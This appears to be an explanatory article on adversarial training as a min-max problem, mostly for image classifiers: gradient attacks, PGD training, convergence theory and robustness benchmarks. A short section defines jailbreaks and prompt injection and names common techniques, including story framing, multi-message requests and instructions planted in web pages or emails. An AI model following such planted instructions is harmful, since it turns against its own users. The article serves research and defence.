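# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, from image classifiers to the safety of generative models

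## What is adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model perform well on inputs deliberately chosen to make it fail. It alternates two steps. The first holds the model fixed and searches for an input on which it does badly. The second trains the model to do better on that input, and then the search begins again on the adjusted model. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers from 2013 onward and gave it its standard mathematical form in 2017. They now also use it on models that generate text or images, to prevent harmful output rather than wrong labels.

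### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Its output depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers that determine how it combines the pixels. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Each training step computes the gradient, which records how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are repeated over many batches of labelled pictures.

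The same calculation can be applied to the input. One can freeze the network, compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and change the picture so that the loss goes up. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ran a search of this kind in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network output a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, an image network of the time, had labelled one set of photographs correctly, but it labelled all of them "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

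They named such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For images, the definition has barely changed, and research continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), like the 2013 work, starts from a natural image and a nearly identical one that the network gets wrong.

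In the 2013 experiments, small changes chosen by a search did more damage than much larger random noise, so general fragility does not explain the errors. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the chosen changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still labelled correctly. The chosen changes also carried over from one network to another. Examples that Szegedy and colleagues built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while random noise of somewhat greater size never fooled it.

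Their search was slow, since it solved a fresh optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in that gradient and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, this changed the network GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda.

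Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to such small changes because they behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose that part of a network multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε times n times the average size of a weight. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so these small changes can add up to a large one. The one-step attack works, but later measurements cast doubt on this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network's behaviour is less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

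A fast attack made it practical to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training data. The error of a small MNIST network on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a standard precaution against overfitting. They got this improvement only when they also attacked the network's inner layers, and the search took so much computation that the experiment stayed small. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained on the average of two losses, one on the clean picture and one on its one-step adversarial version, which they recomputed against the current network throughout training. This reduced their network's error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9% at ε = 0.25. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped (86.2% error in one version, 90.4% in another), so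 the benefit came from the search for bad inputs, not from variety in the data. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

### The min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in passing that their procedure amounts to minimising the worst-case error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made that remark the definition of the task:

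min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the picture x after an attacker has added the change δ, with the correct label still y. The perturbation set S contains every change the attacker may make. The inner maximisation, "max over δ in S", finds the highest loss that any allowed change to this picture can cause. E averages these worst-case losses over D, the source of the pictures and their labels. The outer minimisation, "min over θ", chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible. The solution is the network that does best on average when an attacker who knows the network first alters each picture in the most damaging allowed way.

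For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε. With ε = 0.25, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. This set is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, knows and wants. In the formula, the attacker knows θ completely and wants to cause any error. Mądry and colleagues chose S to stand in for pictures that look alike to a person, and they acknowledged that it does so imperfectly. For example, a digit shifted two pixels to the left looks the same to a person but lies far outside the set.

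If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, then almost no picture from D has an allowed change that fools the network, no matter how an attacker searches for one. With cross-entropy loss, a network that picks a wrong label has given the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that picture is at least log 2, about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.01 would therefore leave at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of pictures open to attack. Defences against particular known attacks offer no comparable guarantee, which is the main reason for the formula's appeal.

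The catch is the word "max". The guarantee holds for the true worst case, and a search that finds only a fairly bad change gives a figure that is too low. For very simple models the true worst case is available by hand. Logistic regression tells two classes apart, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a weighted sum w·x + b. The most damaging allowed change pushes every pixel against the correct label and lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The min-max problem then collapses into an ordinary minimisation, of the average of

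log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model in the normal way to tell 3s from 7s. The worst-case perturbation for a linear model like this can be computed exactly, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. The same formula doesn't give the worst case for a deep network. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, since a 784-pixel digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ altered versions even if each pixel can only move up or down by the full ε. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which essentially repeats the one-step gradient attack many times while keeping the perturbation within the allowed set S.

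### Where the form comes from

The idea of judging a choice by its worst outcome is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who outlined the approach in 1939 and gave it full treatment in a book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald's statistician has to pick a rule for turning observations into decisions without knowing which probability distribution produced the observations. A minimax rule is one whose highest risk, over all the distributions that might be the true one, is as low as possible. Wald described this as a game against Nature, with the statistician choosing the rule and Nature the distribution. (He wrote δ for the rule, which is the statistician's move; in the formula above δ is the opponent's.)

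Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich's tutorial on the rule, reports an example that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave in 1951. One action pays 100 if a certain hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, while another pays 1 in either case. Wald's rule selects the second action. Arrow thought this unreasonable, because Nature has no motive to make the hypothesis false just to spite the person choosing. His objection is much weaker for adversarial examples, because the opponent does have a motive and moves after the developer has fixed the model.

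Sniedovich constructs a table in which the worst-case rule prefers a decision that yields 3 in all ten scenarios to one that averages 450.2 but yields 2 in a single scenario. A related objection applies to adversarial training, because most images a classifier receives don't come from attackers, and a network trained for the worst case may do worse on those images.

Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, links Wald's work to machine learning. It adopted Wald's rule for planning and engineering problems. When a problem contains a quantity whose exact value is unknown, such as the strength of a material, the method considers a set of possible values and looks for the solution that performs best under the worst of them. According to Sniedovich, the idea goes back at least to the 1960s and gained momentum in the mid-1990s. For an image classifier, the unknown quantity is the change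 to the pixels, and the perturbation set S contains its possible values.

The word "adversarial" also appears in the name of a different technique, the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks together. A generator turns random numbers into, for instance, pictures of faces, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is real and did not come from the generator. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. This too is a min-max problem:

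min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where G is the generator, D now stands for the discriminator, x is a real picture and z the random input. But the purpose is imitation. In the ideal case the game ends when the generator's pictures follow the same distribution as the real ones, so that the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time. Adversarial training of a classifier produces no imitations, and its opponent is typically a search that starts afresh on each picture, with no parameters of its own to train. The GAN paper contains a paragraph separating the two ideas because people had already begun to mix them up.

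Adversarial training and GANs share a mathematical difficulty. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that for GANs, the classical conditions under which such a game has a well-behaved solution fail when both sides involve neural networks. Mądry and colleagues face the same difficulty at both levels of their min-max problem, and they rely on experiments to argue that it can be solved in practice.

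### From pictures to prompts

A text generator, such as the model behind a chat assistant, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product depends smoothly on the network's parameters, so a text generator can be trained with gradients, as a classifier can.

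A network that has only learned to continue text will continue a request for instructions on building a weapon much as it would a request for a soup recipe. Developers therefore add safety training, which trains the model further on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, so that it is likely to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. This refusal is a learned tendency in the model's parameters, with no separate mechanism enforcing it, and the right input can defeat it.

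A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who may wrap the request in a story, spread it over several messages, or attach text that an automated search has found to work. In a prompt injection, the user is more likely the victim. Someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of what its user or developer asked for.

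Each of these has the general form of the min-max problem: an attacker chooses an input with the model fixed, and a developer can train on what the attacker found. The perturbation set is harder to carry over. A classifier's attacker starts from a particular picture with a known label and may change it only slightly. Sniedovich would call protection against this local robustness, meaning good performance in a neighbourhood of a given point, and warns that it need not imply good performance anywhere else. Someone writing a jailbreak has no original to stay close to and can write anything, at any length. Researchers working on text and image generators have therefore had to answer whether a method built for small changes to pictures still works when the aim is that no prompt at all draws out harm.

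## How does the alternation between attack and update work?

Before every update, Mądry and colleagues run their search for a fixed number of steps and train on the input where it ends. Let α be the step size of the search and k the number of search steps, with ε still the largest allowed change to a pixel. One turn then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures from the training data.
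2. For each picture x, choose a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of x + δ, and move every entry of δ by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any entry of δ has gone beyond ε or −ε, set it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken k steps.
6. Treat the altered pictures as ordinary training data: compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the parameters θ, and move θ a little in the direction that lowers it.
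7. Return to step 1 with the new θ.

Steps 2 to 5 are projected gradient descent, or PGD. The "projection" is step 4, which returns δ to the perturbation set. As a formula, one search step is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

where "clip" performs the resetting. With k = 1, α = ε and a start at δ = 0, this is the fast gradient sign method. The name is slightly wrong, since the search climbs the loss, and Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, complains that the literature should call it ascent. Small repeated steps beat one large step because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where one computes it. After a short move the best direction may have changed, and PGD checks again.

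Each search step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, as does the update, so training with k = 7 takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues save some computation by running only one search per picture in each turn. Training returns to every picture many times, and each time the search begins from a new random start.

### One turn by hand

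A linear classifier such as logistic regression makes the whole cycle small enough to do on paper. Leave out the constant term b and call y(w·x) the margin, so that the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). The worst margin that an attacker can cause is then

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, show that if the loss is treated as linear near the input, and no input value may change by more than ε, one signed gradient step of size ε gives the change that increases the loss most.

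Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), y = +1 and ε = 0.3. The clean margin is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the classifier is right. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so an attacker can take 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 off the margin, leaving −0.05. The attacker does this with δ = (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3), which moves every entry against the sign of its weight. The classifier gets the altered input, x + δ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), wrong.

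The update then moves the weights against the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w, which is −y(x + δ) / (1 + exp(margin)). At a margin of −0.05, the factor 1 / (1 + exp(margin)) equals 0.512. With step size 1, the update adds 0.512 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) to the weights and gives w = (2.10, −0.74, 0.55). The clean margin is now 1.12 and the absolute weights add up to 3.40. The worst margin is therefore 1.12 − 0.3 × 3.40, or about 0.10, which is positive, so no allowed change to this input fools the classifier any more.

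An ordinary training step on the unaltered x would also have raised the clean margin to 1.12, but it would have increased the sum of the absolute weights to 3.69, and the worst margin would have reached only about 0.01. Most of the difference comes from w₂. The attack raises x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5, so its negative weight counts heavily against the right answer. The adversarial update therefore shrinks that weight toward zero, while the ordinary update hardly changes it.

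Further turns on the same input keep increasing w₂. After five updates, w₂ becomes positive. The attacker's best change to x₂ then flips from +0.3 to −0.3, and the next updates decrease w₂ again. It ends up staying near zero, which is sensible because an attacker who can move x₂ by 0.3 can always reverse the sign of a value of 0.2.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 6 of the algorithm treats the altered picture as fixed, even though the worst change, δ, would be different for different weights θ. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from the 1960s, shows that under certain conditions the developer can still compute a correct gradient without working out how δ changes with θ.

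Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any δ in S can cause on a picture. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

So the gradient at the worst input is the gradient of the worst-case loss, because δ* already maximizes the inner problem. If θ moves slightly, the best change may move slightly too, but near a maximum this doesn't affect the loss to first order. One can check the theorem on the linear example, where the worst margin has a formula. Differentiating y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ with respect to w gives x − ε · sign(w) = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), which equals x + δ.

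Neural networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. Many contain units with a kink, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a vanishingly small share of the parameter space and that training will not land on them. PGD also finds only local maxima, which are changes to the input that no small adjustment can make more damaging. To address this, they imagine an attacker confined to the part of S in which the local maximum is the highest point. The theorem then applies to that weaker attacker, and the update lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found.

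This second reply is weaker than it looks because it provides no guarantee about changes the search missed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which an inner solution short of the maximum produces a zero gradient, so training stalls.

The original argument is also wrong about ties. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that if several changes share the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this direction may raise φ instead. Cevher, who co-wrote that paper, teaches a counterexample with a single parameter θ. The attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ, so φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is equally good, and the search may return δ = 1. The gradient of θδ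 with respect to θ is then 1, so the update makes θ negative, which raises φ, as any move away from 0 would.

Under the full form of Danskin's theorem, when several changes δ* tie for the highest loss, the slope of φ in a direction h is the largest value of h · ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y) over all of them. A step therefore lowers the worst case only if it lowers the loss at every tied change. The faulty proof showed that φ rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, which doesn't follow at a kink. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the practical risk that a step that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can leave it more sensitive to others.

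Minimising a maximum tends to produce ties. In the linear example, they occur whenever a weight is exactly zero, and training was pushing w₂ toward zero.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a fix that computes several adversarial examples per picture and combines their gradients into a direction that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training does better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher says in the lectures that the missing guarantee doesn't seem to matter in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) had already made the same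 point about inexact searches, noting that the theorem doesn't strictly apply but the trained networks do resist the kind of change they trained against.

I would therefore be wary of claims that Danskin's theorem proves adversarial training works. The theorem explains why the update is reasonable to try. The better evidence is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure.

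### How good is the search?

A deep network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has many local maxima. If their heights differed widely, a single run of PGD would be a poor guide to the worst case. To check whether they did, Mądry and colleagues took several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set, and ran it from each point until the loss levelled off.

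The runs' final losses for any one picture were close together, with no extreme outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the latter. The runs ended at different maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points in the set and in directions nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.

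From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds. If so, a network that withstands PGD would also withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it, even though one with unlimited computing power could.

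The conjecture is narrower than the min-max formula, whose inner maximum ranges over every allowed change, however hard it is to find. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. Even 100,000 starts cover very little of a space with 784 dimensions, let alone the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 picture. The experiment does support the claim that more restarts of the same search, on the same loss, are unlikely to help an attacker much.

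### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the picture) of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. They set ε = 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1 and trained with 40 search steps of size 0.01. The resulting network labelled 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it still got right under attack, depended on how hard the attacker tried:

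- 95.6% under the one-step attack
- 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start
- 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts, the strongest attack in their tests

After ordinary training, the same network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under the one-step attack. So adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by less than half a percentage point here and greatly raised accuracy under attack. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell steeply once the attacker could go slightly beyond the ε used in training.

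In the first layer of the trained MNIST network, only 3 of the 32 filters did anything, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on brightness above a threshold and discards the rest, so small changes to dark pixels vanish at the first layer, which gives some idea of how the network resists attacks. This filtering suits MNIST because its digits are nearly pure black and white, which may partly explain why adversarial training did much better there than on photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

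CIFAR-10 was harder. They set ε to 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255 and trained with 7 search steps of size 2. They tried two versions of a residual network, a common design for image recognition, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. The table gives the percentage of the 10,000 test pictures that each network labelled correctly.

| Network and training data | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
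|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary pictures | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Narrow, one-step examples | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Narrow, PGD examples | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary pictures | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, one-step examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and later work has raised the figure considerably. The 20-step attack had full access to the network. When the adversarial examples were made on a separately trained copy instead, the network's accuracy was 64.2%.

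The wide network trained on one-step examples scored 95.1% against that same attack, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered pictures, but zero against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step method produces a very restricted set of changes, and the network overfits to them. The method also computes each change from the correct label, so the change can give the label away, an effect known as label leaking. They add that one-step training works better for small ε, where the loss is close to linear and the one-step attack finds nearly the same inputs as PGD. Still, the result casts doubt on any robustness figure measured only against the attack used in training, including the early one-step results on MNIST from 2014.

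The size of the network also matters. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers, and kept doubling it. The smallest networks could learn to read digits from ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every picture the same label. An attack cannot change an answer that ignores the input, and a network with too little capacity may find no better solution. A robust classifier can need a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, because it has to separate the whole box of altered pictures around each original rather than just the originals.

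### Can the alternation go round in circles?

Adversarial training may not converge even if every search and every update is perfect. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which, each round, the attacker picks the worst change for every input and the developer then picks the best possible model for those altered inputs. The model is linear, with a penalty on large weights. Each input feature averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and the features are independent given the label.

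Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μ| ≤ ε, as x₂ was in the worked example. The attacker can push the average of such a feature to zero or past it, so that in the altered data it points to the wrong class. The developer then fits that data and gives the feature a weight of the opposite sign. The attacker reverses the push, and the developer flips the weight back. Balcan and colleagues prove that a weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features and the penalty is strong enough, the weights never converge.

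A robust solution exists all the same. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Every equilibrium contains the same model, and that model puts zero weight on all non-robust features. In the equilibrium that they construct, the attacker holds back from the largest allowed push and shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero. This leaves the developer no signal to exploit in either direction. (Existence depends on the rules. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues that no equilibrium exists between deterministic players if the attacker leaves alone any input it can't get misclassified.)

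In their experiments, cycling severely reduced robust accuracy. On artificial data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak non-robust ones, alternating training produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the exact worst-case loss, which is possible for a linear model, gave about 70% on both measures. When they trained linear models to distinguish MNIST zeros from ones at ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 20% with alternation and around 80% with the exact method.

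One of Balcan and colleagues' own checks suggests that alternation fails mostly because the developer moves too far on stale examples. In the MNIST test, the developer took five gradient steps after each search. With only one step per search, as in the algorithm of Mądry and colleagues that people use in practice, alternation and the exact method reached similar robust accuracy. Alternation lost about ten points with a second step and almost twenty with a third. Danskin's theorem explains the one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. Except where the weights are zero, the gradient at the worst input is the gradient of the exact worst-case loss, so the first step is the same in both methods. Later steps differ because the attacker would by then have chosen a different input. For this reason, w₂ hovered near zero in the worked example instead of swinging from one large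 value to another.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects more broadly that equilibrium results of this kind cover only toy models and static players, so they can't describe how practical training unfolds. It still finds a related failure in deep networks. Late in training, after the developer reduces the step size of the updates, networks start to memorise non-robust features of the training pictures and become less robust on new pictures. The theorem about linear models doesn't establish this, but the cause is similar.

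### The attacker's loss

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the min-max formula itself. The developer wants to reduce classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Because the error jumps between these two values, it provides no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead. This works for the developer because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so making it low keeps the error low. But the attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound on it need not do that.

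An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a change that would fool the network, as in a four-class example from Cevher's lectures. One allowed change leads the network to give the four labels probabilities of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, where the first label is correct, and another leads to 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0. The cross-entropy is 1.35 for the first change and 0.71 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first and the network still answers correctly, although the second would have fooled it.

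Robey and colleagues conclude that the substitution removes all guarantees of robustness, which seems too strong to me. The log 2 bound still guarantees correct classification under attack for every picture whose true worst-case loss lies below it. But on CIFAR-10, trained networks still fail on about half the pictures under attack, and for those pictures the choice of loss can affect which failures the attacker finds.

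Their remedy gives the two sides different objectives. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for the change to the picture that maximises the network's score for that label minus its score for the correct one. It then keeps the change with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the network has mislabelled the picture. If the true maximum is negative, no adversarial example exists. The developer still minimises cross-entropy on the input the attacker found. The game is no longer zero-sum, because one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss. A related method by Mianjy and Arora, which Robey and colleagues discuss, also changes the attacker's loss and has a proof of convergence for problems with two classes.

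When used as an attack, the new objective finds errors that PGD misses. Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and kept the version that did best on held-out data. Its accuracy was 45.9% under PGD with 40 steps and 43.6% under their attack with 10 steps. This is some evidence against the conjecture that PGD can stand in for all gradient attacks, since their attack also uses gradients. But the gap is only about two points, and the new attack runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels. On the version from the end of training, PGD was slightly stronger, with accuracy at 39.5% under PGD and 40.2% under the new attack.

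The main benefit of training with the new objective is stability. Networks trained with PGD suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls as training continues. In these experiments, it fell from a peak of 46.7% to 39.9% by the end of training, measured under a ten-step PGD attack. With the new objective and the same number of search steps, it fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong loss causes robust overfitting, whereas *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* attributes it to memorised features. The experiment shows that changing the attacker's objective prevents the decline, but it does not quite settle the cause.

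A developer who stops training at the best point gets most of the benefit without the new objective. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step sizes, the best PGD-trained network had 44.4% accuracy (83.7% on clean images), and the best network trained with the new objective had 44.3% (85.4% on clean images). On this evidence, the zero-sum form is wrong in principle for classification error, but correcting it did little to raise the best robustness achieved.

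## How far has it taken image classifiers?

In 2017 adversarial training was one of many proposed defences, and most of the others soon failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers had presented all nine as able to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the network and its defence completely. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which means they spoiled the gradient that the attacker's search follows but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

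Some of these defences put a step such as rounding in front of the network, so that the gradient is zero or undefined. Others alter the image or the network at random, which makes the gradient from a single run unreliable for the attacker's search. A third kind passes the image through a very long chain of computations, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers have a general technique for each kind. For the first, they can replace the added step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the second, they can average the gradient over many random draws. For the third, they can rewrite the search in terms of variables whose gradients don't vanish or explode.

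One defence recoded each pixel as a row of zeros and ones showing which brightness thresholds it exceeded. Its inventors combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). But the network had trained against a weak search for adversarial examples, and a better search, which used a smooth approximation of the recoding, cut its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without recoding.

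Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the original claims for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and they list its accuracy under attack as 47%. This result makes sense, since PGD training needs a useful gradient at every step and contains nothing designed to block one. They concluded that anyone proposing a defence should test it with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

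### A common test

Researchers continued to test their own defences, often with plain PGD, which can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 leaves every label the same, but the probability of the correct label now rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with almost this problem. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate.

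They proposed a loss that rescaling cannot affect. Let z be the network's scores, y the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores. The attacker maximises

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

This is positive only when a wrong label has the highest score. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the fraction's value, because the top and bottom are multiplied by the same amount.

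Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as misclassified if any succeeds. Two use APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a variant of the new loss that targets particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the label. The fourth is a random search that uses no gradients, which helps when a defence has obfuscated them.

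Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. But using a form of adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since one variant fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

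AutoAttack became the standard test of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Even a good test gives only an upper limit on robustness, so RobustBench also records lower figures when someone finds a stronger attack. One entry, which adds an operation to an already trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that uses a smooth approximation like that of Athalye and colleagues.

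### From 44% to 74%

The table tracks CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 across selected RobustBench entries. The first number in a wide residual network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width. The 2019 entry without extra images uses TRADES (a training loss explained below in the discussion of ordinary accuracy) and an ε very slightly under 8/255.

| Year | Network | Added training pictures | Unaltered (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
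|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10 | 65.88 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The 2024 network still led the table on 2 April 2026. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench had an accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack and 75.22% on unaltered pictures.

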